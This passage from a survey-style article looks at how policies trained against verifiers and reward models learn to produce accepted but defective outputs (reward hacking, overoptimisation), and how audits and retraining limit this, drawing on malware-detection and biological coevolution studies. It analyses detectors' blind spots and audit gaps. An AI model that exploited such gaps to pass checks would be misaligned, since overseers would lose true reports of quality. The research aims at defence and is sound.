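Moya and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where the policy chose from fixed lists of responses, a third correct, a third defective but accepted, and a third rejected. Ordinary training increased the accepted defects. The projected correction steadily reduced them and increased correct responses, while the direct push at first reduced both accepted defects and correct responses. When the policy was a neural network, the undetected rate stayed high if audits covered only a small fraction of the accepted defects, and fell almost to zero if they covered enough.

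They then returned to the digit task from the earlier section, in which the verifier checked only the last two digits and ordinary training left just 2.2% of answers correct. Before that training, 30.5% of answers were correct and 39.1% were accepted defects. Five runs with each kind of correction gave these averages on test prompts:

| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct, projected correction | Undetected rate, projected correction | Correct, direct push | Undetected rate, direct push |
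|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

Both corrections prevented the collapse, even when a quarter of accepted answers were audited. At that level, the projected version averaged 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection made no clear difference to the final result. Each run's test had only 128 answers, so a gap of one percentage point is about one answer. But the projected version improved faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of its answers were correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the direct push.

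The verifier did not learn in these experiments. It still checked only two digits at the end. The audits were a second detector that acted directly on the policy.

The task was also unusually favourable to audits. At the start, more than half of the accepted answers were defective, nearly all because of the same trick, and the audits were always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers therefore found a defect about once in every ten outputs. Zhang's accepted programs were defective only about 7% of the time and had no common trick, so finding one defect would have revealed much less about the others.

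### How long audits take to find a defect

Now suppose 5% of outputs have a hidden defect that the detector always accepts, and the developer audits a random 1% of outputs. The chance that an output is both defective and audited is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, so the first audited defect comes after 2,000 outputs on average.

If the auditors recognise only 30% of these defects, the chance drops to 0.015%, and the first recognised case comes after about 6,700 outputs on average. By then the detector has accepted around 330 hidden defects, all of which may have earned a reward. The auditors also have a 5% chance of recognising none of these defects in the first 20,000 outputs.

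Auditing more outputs finds defects sooner but does not lower the cost of finding each one. Whether the developer audits 1% or 10% of outputs, it takes 67 audits on average to find and recognise a defect, which costs about $670 at $10 per audit. If the defect rate falls to 0.5%, each discovery costs ten times as much, so the return on each audit falls as auditing reduces defects. As in the inspection game, an owner who considers only the immediate return will stop auditing before the defects are gone. But the immediate return understates the value of a label, because one label can also help prevent many later defects.

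Imperfect auditors also create false labels. For every defect they recognise, they approve more than two other defects as correct, and a detector trained on those audits learns to treat such outputs as correct. The auditors will measure a defect rate of 1.5% instead of 5%, and more audits will make that estimate more precise without removing the error. Planting known defects among the audited outputs would reveal the recognition rate and let the owner correct the estimate.

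A clean result is therefore weak evidence that defects are rare. If perfect auditors check 300 random outputs and find no defects, the owner can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. If the auditors recognise only 30% of defects, the owner can only be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.3%.

The 30% figure could also mean either that the auditors have a 30% chance of noticing each defect, or that they always recognise some kinds and never recognise others. In the first case they will eventually recognise every kind, but in the second no number of audits will produce a label for the kinds they never recognise.

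A developer can find defects sooner with the same number of audits by auditing suspicious outputs more often. Suppose 10% of outputs look suspicious and contain three-fifths of the hidden defects. If the developer spends 80% of the audits on them, the first audited defect comes after about 410 outputs on average instead of 2,000 (counting defects whether or not the auditors recognise them). But the first audited defect that doesn't look suspicious comes after 22,500 outputs instead of 5,000. That delay matters if training is moving the policy towards defects that look innocent. Helmbold's *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* studies a basic version of this problem by calculating how many mistakes a learner must accept if it requests fewer labels.

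### Missing data, missing labels and limited capacity

A detector can fail to learn about a defect for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. It may lack data because the defect hasn't appeared in the data its owner has collected, which calls for more varied outputs. It may lack labels because the defect is in the data but nobody has identified it, which calls for audits. Or it may lack capacity because no rule it could learn would separate the defect from correct work.

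To find out whether the problem is data, labels or capacity, the owner can look for examples of the missed defect, label them and retrain the detector. If the owner finds none, the problem is data. If the detector starts to catch the defect after retraining, the problem was labels. If it still misjudges the examples it was trained on, the problem is probably capacity, although a poor training method could produce the same result.

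A detector can have too little capacity to tell correct answers from defects. For example, a detector might give an answer some points for its tone and some for the strength of its evidence, and accept it if the total is high enough. Suppose confident answers with strong evidence and hedged answers with weak evidence are correct, and the other two combinations are defects. Each pair includes each tone and each level of evidence once, so the two pairs have the same combined score. The correct answers therefore can't both score higher than both defects, and the detector will misjudge at least one of the four combinations, however many labelled examples it gets.

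Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove a much more general limit in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces artificial images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is an adaptive detector with ideal feedback, since whoever trains it always knows which images are real. Yet a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish the full range of real images from a fixed collection of roughly p/ε² of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest difference in average score that counts as undetectable. A generator could therefore go undetected by memorising that many real images and producing only those.

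Suppose a detector can run only 1,000 yes-or-no tests on an image. By a standard bound, a random sample of about 2,120 real images is enough to give a 95% chance that, on every test, the proportion of yes results is within five percentage points of the proportion for the full range of real images. A generator that only repeated those 2,120 images would then get nearly normal results on every test. Showing the detector more real images wouldn't help, because it would still have only the same 1,000 tests.

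The fault is a lack of variety across the collection, and each image is fine on its own, so the theorem doesn't directly show that a small detector must miss individual bad outputs. Arora and colleagues also prove that, for a large enough generator, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator can do no better than guess. An adaptive detector can therefore reach equilibrium with the maker while a serious fault remains.

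Making the discriminator bigger may not be enough either. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, use pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random input into a longer output that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If pseudorandom generators of a certain simple kind exist, as cryptographers generally assume, then for many targets there are generators of moderate size whose output is far from the target, and no discriminator of practical size can detect the difference. (The result covers discriminators whose scores don't change too sharply with small changes in the input.)

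Arora and colleagues suggest that the limit may apply to people too. If human vision works like a neural network of moderate capacity, a generator could produce images that look realistic to us without having learned the full range of real images.

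## What have direct comparisons in security and biology shown?

The cleanest test of these ideas is to run the same contest twice, once with one side held fixed and once with both sides free to change. Few studies do this, and the best examples come from malware detection and biology. Malware researchers can leave one copy of a classifier unchanged and retrain another, while biologists can keep one species frozen as its enemy evolves.

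### Malware detectors with and without updates

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published malware classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained the classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on those from the next two years. They left some copies unchanged and retrained others every month, after labelling either all the new apps or only the small share the classifier was least certain about.

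They scored each copy by F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that really are malware with the share of malware that gets flagged. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either share is low. When training and test apps came from a random mix of all three years, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. The average monthly scores on later apps were much lower:

| | Apps labelled over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
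|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% labelled each month | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% labelled each month | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All labelled each month | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

About 30 labels a month gave Drebin more than half of the benefit of full labelling, and a tenth of the labels gave both classifiers more than nine-tenths of that benefit. The frozen copies missed 3,851 and 5,689 malicious apps, so their undetected rates were roughly 5% and 8%. Because malware made up only 10% of apps, these rates could hardly have been much higher.

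The frozen copies performed poorly partly because of their training mix, as well as their age. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, its score without updates rose from 0.32 to 0.53, which is higher than the score with 1% labelling. It missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. Full monthly retraining on the adjusted mix scored 0.74, so the benefit of retraining shrank from 0.36 to 0.21. Comparing an updated detector with a badly tuned fixed one therefore exaggerates the benefit of updating.

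### Retraining on better labels

The benefit of retraining also depends on the quality of the new labels. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 1.1 million programs that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. Every version of the detector was retrained weekly. One version learned from the antivirus verdicts available at the time and from its own confident verdicts. Another also received an average of 80 expert reviews a day. With false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, the detector missed 28% of malware without the reviews and 11% with them. With ten reviews a day, it missed 23%.

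The version without reviews made the mistake described in the last section. It labeled a malicious file as harmless in the training data if no antivirus product had yet flagged the file and the detector was not confident that it was malicious. Such files were common. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scans, while only 0.25% lost that many. The reviewers therefore examined the most suspicious of the files that would otherwise have been labeled harmless, since only a finding of malware would change the label.

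The expert reviews were simulated, however. Each one revealed the antivirus verdict from at least eight months later. Detection was 82% when the simulated reviewers recognised only 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files. The final scoring also used the later verdicts to label files as malware, so malware that the antivirus products never recognised could not count as a miss.

Eighty reviews also covered a relatively large share of this sample, which averaged about 1,200 new files a day. *DRMD* (2025) compares the same number, an estimate of what an average company can review, with an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to the Google Play Store each day. According to *CITADEL* (2025), methods for keeping malware detectors up to date still tend to assume a continuous supply of labels, which is impractical at the scale of Android malware.

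### Malware detection in 2026

More recent results show the same decay over a longer period. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Six kinds of classifier trained on the permissions, code and other static features of apps from 2013 scored between 0.89 and 0.92 on apps from 2014, but between 0.28 and 0.36 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

A method by Chen, Ding and Wagner, which retrains monthly on a limited number of new labels, scored 0.62 on those later years with 50 labels a month and 0.71 with 400. Going from 200 labels to 400 added less than half a percentage point. CADE, another method for adapting to change, scored only 0.21 with 400 labels, worse than the frozen classifiers, which had no training data from after 2013. These methods use different models from the frozen classifiers, so the comparison is less controlled than Pendlebury's.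 But the gap between the two methods suggests that new labels are not enough if the detector uses them badly. Even with monthly retraining, the better method never regained the 0.96 it scored on apps from 2014. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, likewise warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### Ordinary change and evasion

Some of the decay is ordinary drift, not a response to the detector. Developers of harmless apps add features and adopt new programming tools, while malware writers try to make their products look harmless. Kamol and colleagues measured how far each group had moved from its 2013 starting point and found that the harmless apps had changed more. A test on later samples mixes these causes, and *TIF* (2025) treats deliberate evasion as a separate question that such tests leave open. The recovery after retraining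 is therefore good evidence that a detector has to be updated as its data change, but weaker evidence about makers who respond to the detector.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, came closer to separating the two. They trained one classifier on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks, then tested it without updates on files from the next 12 weeks. They also tested it on 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first but at least five detected a month or more later. These evasive files came from the whole collection period, including the training year, so they were not especially new.

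The classifier scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time on the ordinary later files and 95.4% of the time on the evasive files. The same classifier, tested with the same harmless files, therefore ranked a pair wrongly about 15 times as often when the malicious files were evasive. Twelve weeks of ordinary change had worsened its performance much less than evasion did.

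Joyce and colleagues prefer another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Much of that fall is an artefact, because the measure drops when malware is rarer, and malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of the evasive one. The classifier still scored 0.899 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, even though malware made up less than 1% of that test. Novelty alone therefore doesn't explain why the evasive files were so hard. The way those files were selected doesn't prove that their writers had tuned them against antivirus products, because it would also pick out files that were hard to recognise by accident.

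A detector can also train on simulated evasion in advance. In *REPLICANT* (2026), detectors trained this way stopped more than 90% of attacks that used familiar disguises, but fewer than 10% when the attacker could use a wider range of unfamiliar ones.

### Worms facing a fixed or an evolving bacterium

Biologists can control how a parasite adapts to its host. Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen*, bred the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for 30 generations alongside the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, which can kill a worm within a day. Here the bacterium is the maker, the worm's defences are the detector, and a successful infection is an undetected defect.

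In one condition, every generation of worms was exposed to the same strain of *Serratia* bacteria. In another, the researchers collected bacteria from worms that had died within 24 hours and used them to infect the next generation, so the bacteria evolved too. Control worms were not exposed to *Serratia*. The experiment also varied how well the worms could adapt. Worms in some populations could only fertilise themselves, which produces nearly uniform offspring. Worms in others could only mate with another worm and mix their genes (outcross). Ordinary wild-type worms could do either. Each condition had five populations of each type.

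All the self-fertilising worm populations that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations. The self-fertilising populations that faced the fixed strain survived, as did all other populations in every condition. In the populations that died out, deaths had more than tripled in ten generations because the bacteria had become more infective and the worms had not adapted.

In the wild-type populations, outcrossing rose from 20% to over 70% within eight generations, whether or not the bacteria evolved. It then fell back to the level of the control worms in populations facing the fixed strain, but stayed high in those facing evolving bacteria. Outcrossing has a drawback, since males bear no offspring, and it helped mainly while the worms had something new to adapt to. An owner has the same incentive to cut inspections once they stop finding defects.

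Morran and colleagues also tested worms and bacteria from different points in the experiment against each other. The evolved bacteria killed more of the original worms than the original bacteria did, and the evolved wild-type worms survived the evolved bacteria better than their ancestors did, so both had improved. The death rate at the end was about the same as at the start, so anyone who looked only at that rate could have missed both changes. Morran, Parrish and Gelarden found in *Temporal dynamics of outcrossing and host mortality rates in host-pathogen experimental coevolution* that the death rate rose during the first ten generations, while most worms still fertilised themselves, and fell after outcrossing had become common.

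This supports the prediction that an adaptive detector can hold its undetected rate steady against an adaptive maker if it adapts fast enough. But the result does not hold for every parasite. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) found that the parasite has to be very harmful to keep outcrossing common. *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (Masri, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) found in two experiments with another bacterium that outcrossing males became rarer instead of more common. The males, through which the host adapts, were worse at surviving that parasite.

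### A virus facing constant or evolving bacteria

The worm experiment held the maker fixed. Paterson and colleagues (2010) did the reverse in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, using a virus that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes the design. In one set of flasks, the researchers purified the virus at each transfer and added it to fresh bacteria from a frozen ancestral stock, so the virus could adapt but the bacteria could not. In the other set, they moved 1% of the whole culture to a new flask every 48 hours, and both species evolved.

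The virus's genes changed significantly faster when the bacteria could evolve, and the fastest-changing genes were those it used for infection. Experiments with another virus and *E. coli* gave a similar result. Dalvi's spammers likewise had reason to alter only the features that the filter measured. Once the maker can get past a fixed detector, it has less to gain from further change, whereas an adaptive detector keeps presenting new obstacles. The virus's faster change is weak evidence about which side came out ahead, because it does not necessarily mean more successful infections.

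Coevolution between host and parasite can also stop. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews early laboratory studies in which it lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where one cycle means that the bacteria evolve resistance and the virus then overcomes it. It stopped when the bacteria altered the surface molecules to which the virus attaches and the virus could not evolve a way round the change. The self-fertilising worms lost because they could not adapt to their parasite, whereas in these studies the parasite could not adapt to its host. How long coevolution lasts depends largely on which side runs out of possible responses first.

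### Why some birds accept cuckoo eggs

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the host often raises the cuckoo chick at the expense of its own. Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong but still accept many cuckoo eggs. One explanation is that hosts that check their eggs can mistake their own for a cuckoo's. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes this problem for reed warblers, whose own eggs vary within a clutch. They will throw out their own eggs if their rule for rejecting eggs is too strict, and accept any cuckoo egg if it is too lax.

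Suppose, using invented figures, that a warbler lays four eggs, a cuckoo replaces one of them, and an accepted cuckoo chick destroys the other three. A host that removes the cuckoo egg saves three young. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, a host that rejects suspicious eggs has a 30% chance of throwing out one of its own. If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejection saves more young than it loses only if 3p > 0.3 × (1 − p), or p is above about 9%. If better mimicry means the host saves its brood only half the time, p must be above about 17%. As in the inspection game, the rate of cheating that makes a check worthwhile depends on the checker's losses.

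Reed warblers miss a far larger share of foreign eggs when the eggs resemble their own. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports experiments in which they rejected 61.8% of 204 eggs painted plain brown or blue, but only 3.6% of 28 eggs from another nest of their own species. Great reed warblers rejected 92.9% of the painted eggs and 13.6% of the eggs from their own species.

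Reed warblers' behaviour also changes with the risk from cuckoos. The University of Cambridge describes work by Thorogood and Davies at Wicken Fen, where cuckoos have become much rarer while the warbler population has stayed stable. The warblers there are now much less likely to throw out an egg than they were in the 1980s. This is what one would expect if throwing out eggs has drawbacks, although the researchers could not compare the fen with an identical one where cuckoos had remained common.

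### Equilibrium or lag

*Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* sets out two rival explanations for why hosts accept cuckoo eggs. Lotem and colleagues and Takasu argue that a population that accepts some eggs and rejects others may be at an equilibrium between losses from parasitism and losses from mistakes. Rothstein argues that the mutation for rejecting cuckoo eggs has not yet appeared in species that accept them.

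The best evidence for a lag comes from hosts that accept eggs quite unlike their own, and *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* gives examples. A host should be able to remove an obviously foreign egg with little risk of a mistake, so recognition errors don't explain well why it keeps the egg. They explain acceptance much better where cuckoo eggs are good copies and cuckoos are scarce, so each view may be right about different species. A simple lag seems unlikely for reed warblers at Wicken Fen, since these birds could reject eggs and did so less often as the danger declined.

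A third possibility is that an individual bird has not yet learned to reject foreign eggs. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* finds that inexperienced great reed warblers accept foreign eggs, while older ones refine their judgment as they lay. Earlier experiments showed that great reed warblers reject moderately good copies of their own eggs more often after seeing a cuckoo near the nest or finding an obviously foreign egg in it.

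A miss rate measured at one moment cannot show whether a detector has settled on a sensible compromise, is still learning, or has never been able to learn. A change in the risk can help distinguish these cases, because a detector at equilibrium should become stricter when defects become more common or more harmful, whereas one that lacks any defence will not respond.

### Differences from a trained detector

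The largest difference between biological and trained detectors is feedback. A worm that fails to stop an infection may die, and its genes become rarer in the next generation. These deaths correct the population without anyone having to identify the missed defect. A trained detector is corrected only if someone labels what it missed. The biological results therefore describe detectors that get far more feedback than most trained ones.

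The makers also differ. When hosts become stricter, a cuckoo cannot switch to laying the host's own eggs, and a virus cannot stop infecting. They can only improve their disguise or become rarer. A programmer or a model in training can often produce correct work instead, so the cuckoo and virus cases are a better guide to the miss rate than to the undetected rate.

Finally, a parasite faces many slightly different detectors, whereas a deployed filter usually applies one rule to everything. *When perfection isn't enough* estimates how much this matters for fork-tailed drongos, African birds whose egg markings differ from one female to the next. African cuckoos as a population copy drongo eggs almost perfectly, but any one cuckoo's egg may not match the eggs in the nest where she lays it. A model based on rejection experiments predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs, compared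 with 35.9% in a simulated population where drongo eggs did not vary between females.

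## Is a reward model a fixed or an adaptive detector?

A reward model is a fixed detector during a round of training. If its developer then collects human judgments of the new policy's outputs and retrains the reward model on them, it is an adaptive detector from one round to the next. It then resembles the malware classifiers that researchers retrained every month, except that the policy is trained against the reward model itself between updates.

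### Thousands of steps against one detector

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes training a policy against a fixed reward model. In the last stage of training, Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In each iteration, the policy generated 512 answers, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm updated the policy eight times, once for every 64 answers. The policy therefore changed 1,600 to 3,200 times, while the reward model scored about 100,000 to 200,000 answers without changing. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run lasted 18 to 37 hours, whereas new human judgments arrived once a week.

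In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how such a run affects the reward model's reliability. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. Early in training, both reward models gave a policy similar scores. Later, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the policy's apparent progress came from errors peculiar to that reward model. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues caution that the two reward models may also share errors, which this comparison would not reveal.

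### How often developers retrain

To keep the reward model reliable, Bai and colleagues showed raters answers from their newest policies for about five weeks, updating the policies roughly weekly. For each update, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and trained a new policy against it. Because training makes a policy's answers less varied, they showed raters answers from several policy versions at once.

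Bai and colleagues also checked whether the new outputs mattered or only the extra data. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. They trained another's on the same number, but a third of the comparisons involved answers that an earlier reward model had scored highest among several, and a third involved answers from trained policies. All other settings were the same, and raters clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data, so the gain did not depend on having more labels. However, they think their raters probably improved during the project, which would also have made the later labels better.

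Answers also became harder for the reward model to judge as the policy improved. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons between early answers but only 67% of comparisons between answers from trained policies.

Meta followed a similar routine for *Llama 2*, collecting comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the chat model. According to the report, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on the new chat model's outputs, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in all.

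Even so, the resulting detector missed many unsafe answers. Meta used a separate reward model for safety, and a low enough safety score overrode the helpfulness score. At the threshold Meta chose, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe according to the raters, but even by the raters' own standard it missed 45% of the unsafe answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent account, covering Meta's models for casual conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. After releasing a version, it sampled conversations from users and internal testers, had annotators compare answers, trained new reward models, and trained the next version against them.

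Meta also took precautions that suit a committed detector. It filtered the comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward either in itself. It also trained a second reward model that compares two answers directly, and used it to evaluate finished models but not to train them. A policy therefore could not directly exploit the second model's errors during training, although both reward models learned from the annotators' preferences and could share the annotators' mistakes.

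Week-long trials with users were a further check. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement over the version they were compared with. This is good evidence that the reward models tracked what Meta wanted. But Meta's goal was engagement, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the answers were true.

Other developers never retrain the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses an existing open reward model and no new human labels. Its only adjustment for the policy's likely response is a length penalty, so the reward model is a fixed detector throughout training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers of production systems rarely stop after one pass and update the preference data and reward models repeatedly. Some newer methods revise the reward model within a single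 run, and the next section covers them.

### A formula for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of training against a fixed reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the source of the earlier example about answer length. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for true quality.

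The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Training beyond the point where a higher score still means higher quality is called *overoptimisation*. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The logarithm is natural. The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to the data, and this β is not the penalty strength, which has the same symbol. Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so their gold reward began to fall at a larger d.

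The slope of R is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. R therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its height is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(4), or about 55, and its height is about 10.9.

Now suppose that the developer divides the same total distance into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. A round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives:

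R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from retraining is βd log k. This stretches the curve by a factor of k in both directions, so its peak is k times as far out and k times as high. With four rounds, the peak moves from about 55 to 218, and its height rises from 10.9 to 43.7.

| Total distance d | Gold reward, one round | Gold reward, two rounds | Gold reward, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
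| 25 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| 55 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 26.2 |
| 109 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 36.9 |
| 218 | −16.8 | 13.5 | 43.7 |
| 600 | −167.6 | −84.5 | −1.3 |

Retraining postpones the decline but does not remove it. Within each round, the best stopping point is still at a distance of 55, as it was without retraining. A developer who trains for a distance of 150 in every round gains almost nothing from any of them, and after four rounds the policy is slightly worse than at the start. Retraining helps when it divides the training into short enough rounds.

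The formula also predicts diminishing returns from additional rounds. At a total distance of 55, a second round adds 7.6 to the gold reward, a third adds 4.5, and a fourth adds 3.2.

### The limits of the formula

Only the proportions between the numbers in the table are useful. A distance of 55 is a KL divergence of about 3,000, whereas in Bai and colleagues' runs the divergence typically stayed below 100 for most of training.

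Gao and colleagues derived the extension to several rounds but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They also warn that the original formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. This matters for retraining because splitting the same distance into more rounds keeps each round closer to its starting point. The predicted gain, βd log k, grows without limit as the number of rounds k increases, so it can hold only up to some maximum k.

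Retraining also doesn't change the α term. Gao and colleagues link this term to a milder kind of error. A reward model's score is partly noise, so picking the highest-scoring answers selects for both quality and noise that happens to raise the score. If noise and quality are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any rise in the score is real and 20% is not. This error makes progress smaller than it looks, but it can't make the gold reward fall. A retrained reward model with equally noisy scores would have the same shortfall.

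A theoretical result points to the same conclusion about detectors that never change. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that pursues a reward fixed in advance and based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, optimising an imperfect reward to some extent is better than not optimising it, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractical amount of information about what people want. They suggest continually updating the reward as one possible remedy, but leave open when it would work.

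### Four rounds with a simulated rater

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the experiment that the 2022 paper left for later. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "iterated" means in several rounds. The experiment used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing such methods cheaply. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the rater. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

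In each of the four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions it had not trained on. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

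Retraining helped substantially. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, provided each round began from the original policy. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward also narrowed with each round.

#### Which comparisons to train on

The developer can train each new reward model on the latest comparisons alone, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed number of comparisons sampled from all rounds. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data as the others, so its advantage could come from keeping the old data, from having more data, or from both.

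The reward models trained on only the latest comparisons are better evidence for adaptation, because they did much better in the fourth round than in the first with no more data. This result agrees with the equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of accumulating data because it started with so little. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 in total by the fourth. If a similar threshold applied to their models, crossing it would have produced a large gain, and a developer who starts with a million comparisons should not expect the same gain.

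#### Which reward models to use

A developer can combine the reward models from all rounds instead of merging the data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their internal parameters. With the smaller reward models, no combination clearly beat the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results from training on all the data.

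#### Where to restart the policy

The choice of starting policy mattered most after a policy had already overoptimised. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable, although it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then their answers were so uniform that training had little variety to select from.

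A compromise method started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. It improved steadily but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most, so a better detector does not automatically undo the damage that an earlier one allowed. These results also limit how far the formula for k rounds applies, because it assumes that each round adds to the distance of the last, and the most reliable method went back to the initial policy each time.

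*Llama 2* reports a related problem. Meta trained each policy, up to the third version, only on the best answers sampled from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhymes. Meta then trained on the best answers from all earlier versions, and says this solved the problem.

#### Flattening gains

Most methods improved little after the third round. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) describes the same pattern for image generators, where repeated retraining kept improving the reward model, but only marginally after several rounds.

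Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, whichever options they chose, and the average scores understate it. In every round, the full distribution of the reward model's scores moved away from that of the gold rewards again at high KL divergence.

They also explain why the convergence theory for repeated retraining offers no guarantee here. The theory requires that a small change in the detector cause only a small change in the maker's outputs, but a policy trained by PPO can respond strongly to a small change in reward. By the KL formula for the best possible policy, at the penalty strength they used, 0.0001, a difference of 0.001 in reward would multiply the odds between two answers by about 22,000. Real training stops far short of that policy, but the condition still can't be assumed to hold.

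The experiment used small models and only four rounds. Meta's reward models for *CharacterFlywheel* started from a 70-billion-parameter model, more than 400 times as large as the largest model in this experiment. The flattening may well come later for larger reward models, since Wolf and colleagues found that size helped.

### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can also go wrong. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that each of the policy's outputs both earns a reward now and becomes part of the data for the next reward model. Ordinary training accounts for only the first effect. In their model, a policy trained to account for both would avoid answers that the current reward model overrates, because retraining would be expected to correct the error. Makers in the model by Zrnic and colleagues showed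 the same kind of restraint when they anticipated the detector's reaction.

Without that foresight, the policy concentrates on outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those outputs can reinforce the error. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*. In their tests with small neural networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality, so new labels could not fully correct it. They propose penalizing each output according to how it would shift the next reward model, and report that this prevented collapse in simulations and in training a language model with about a billion parameters.

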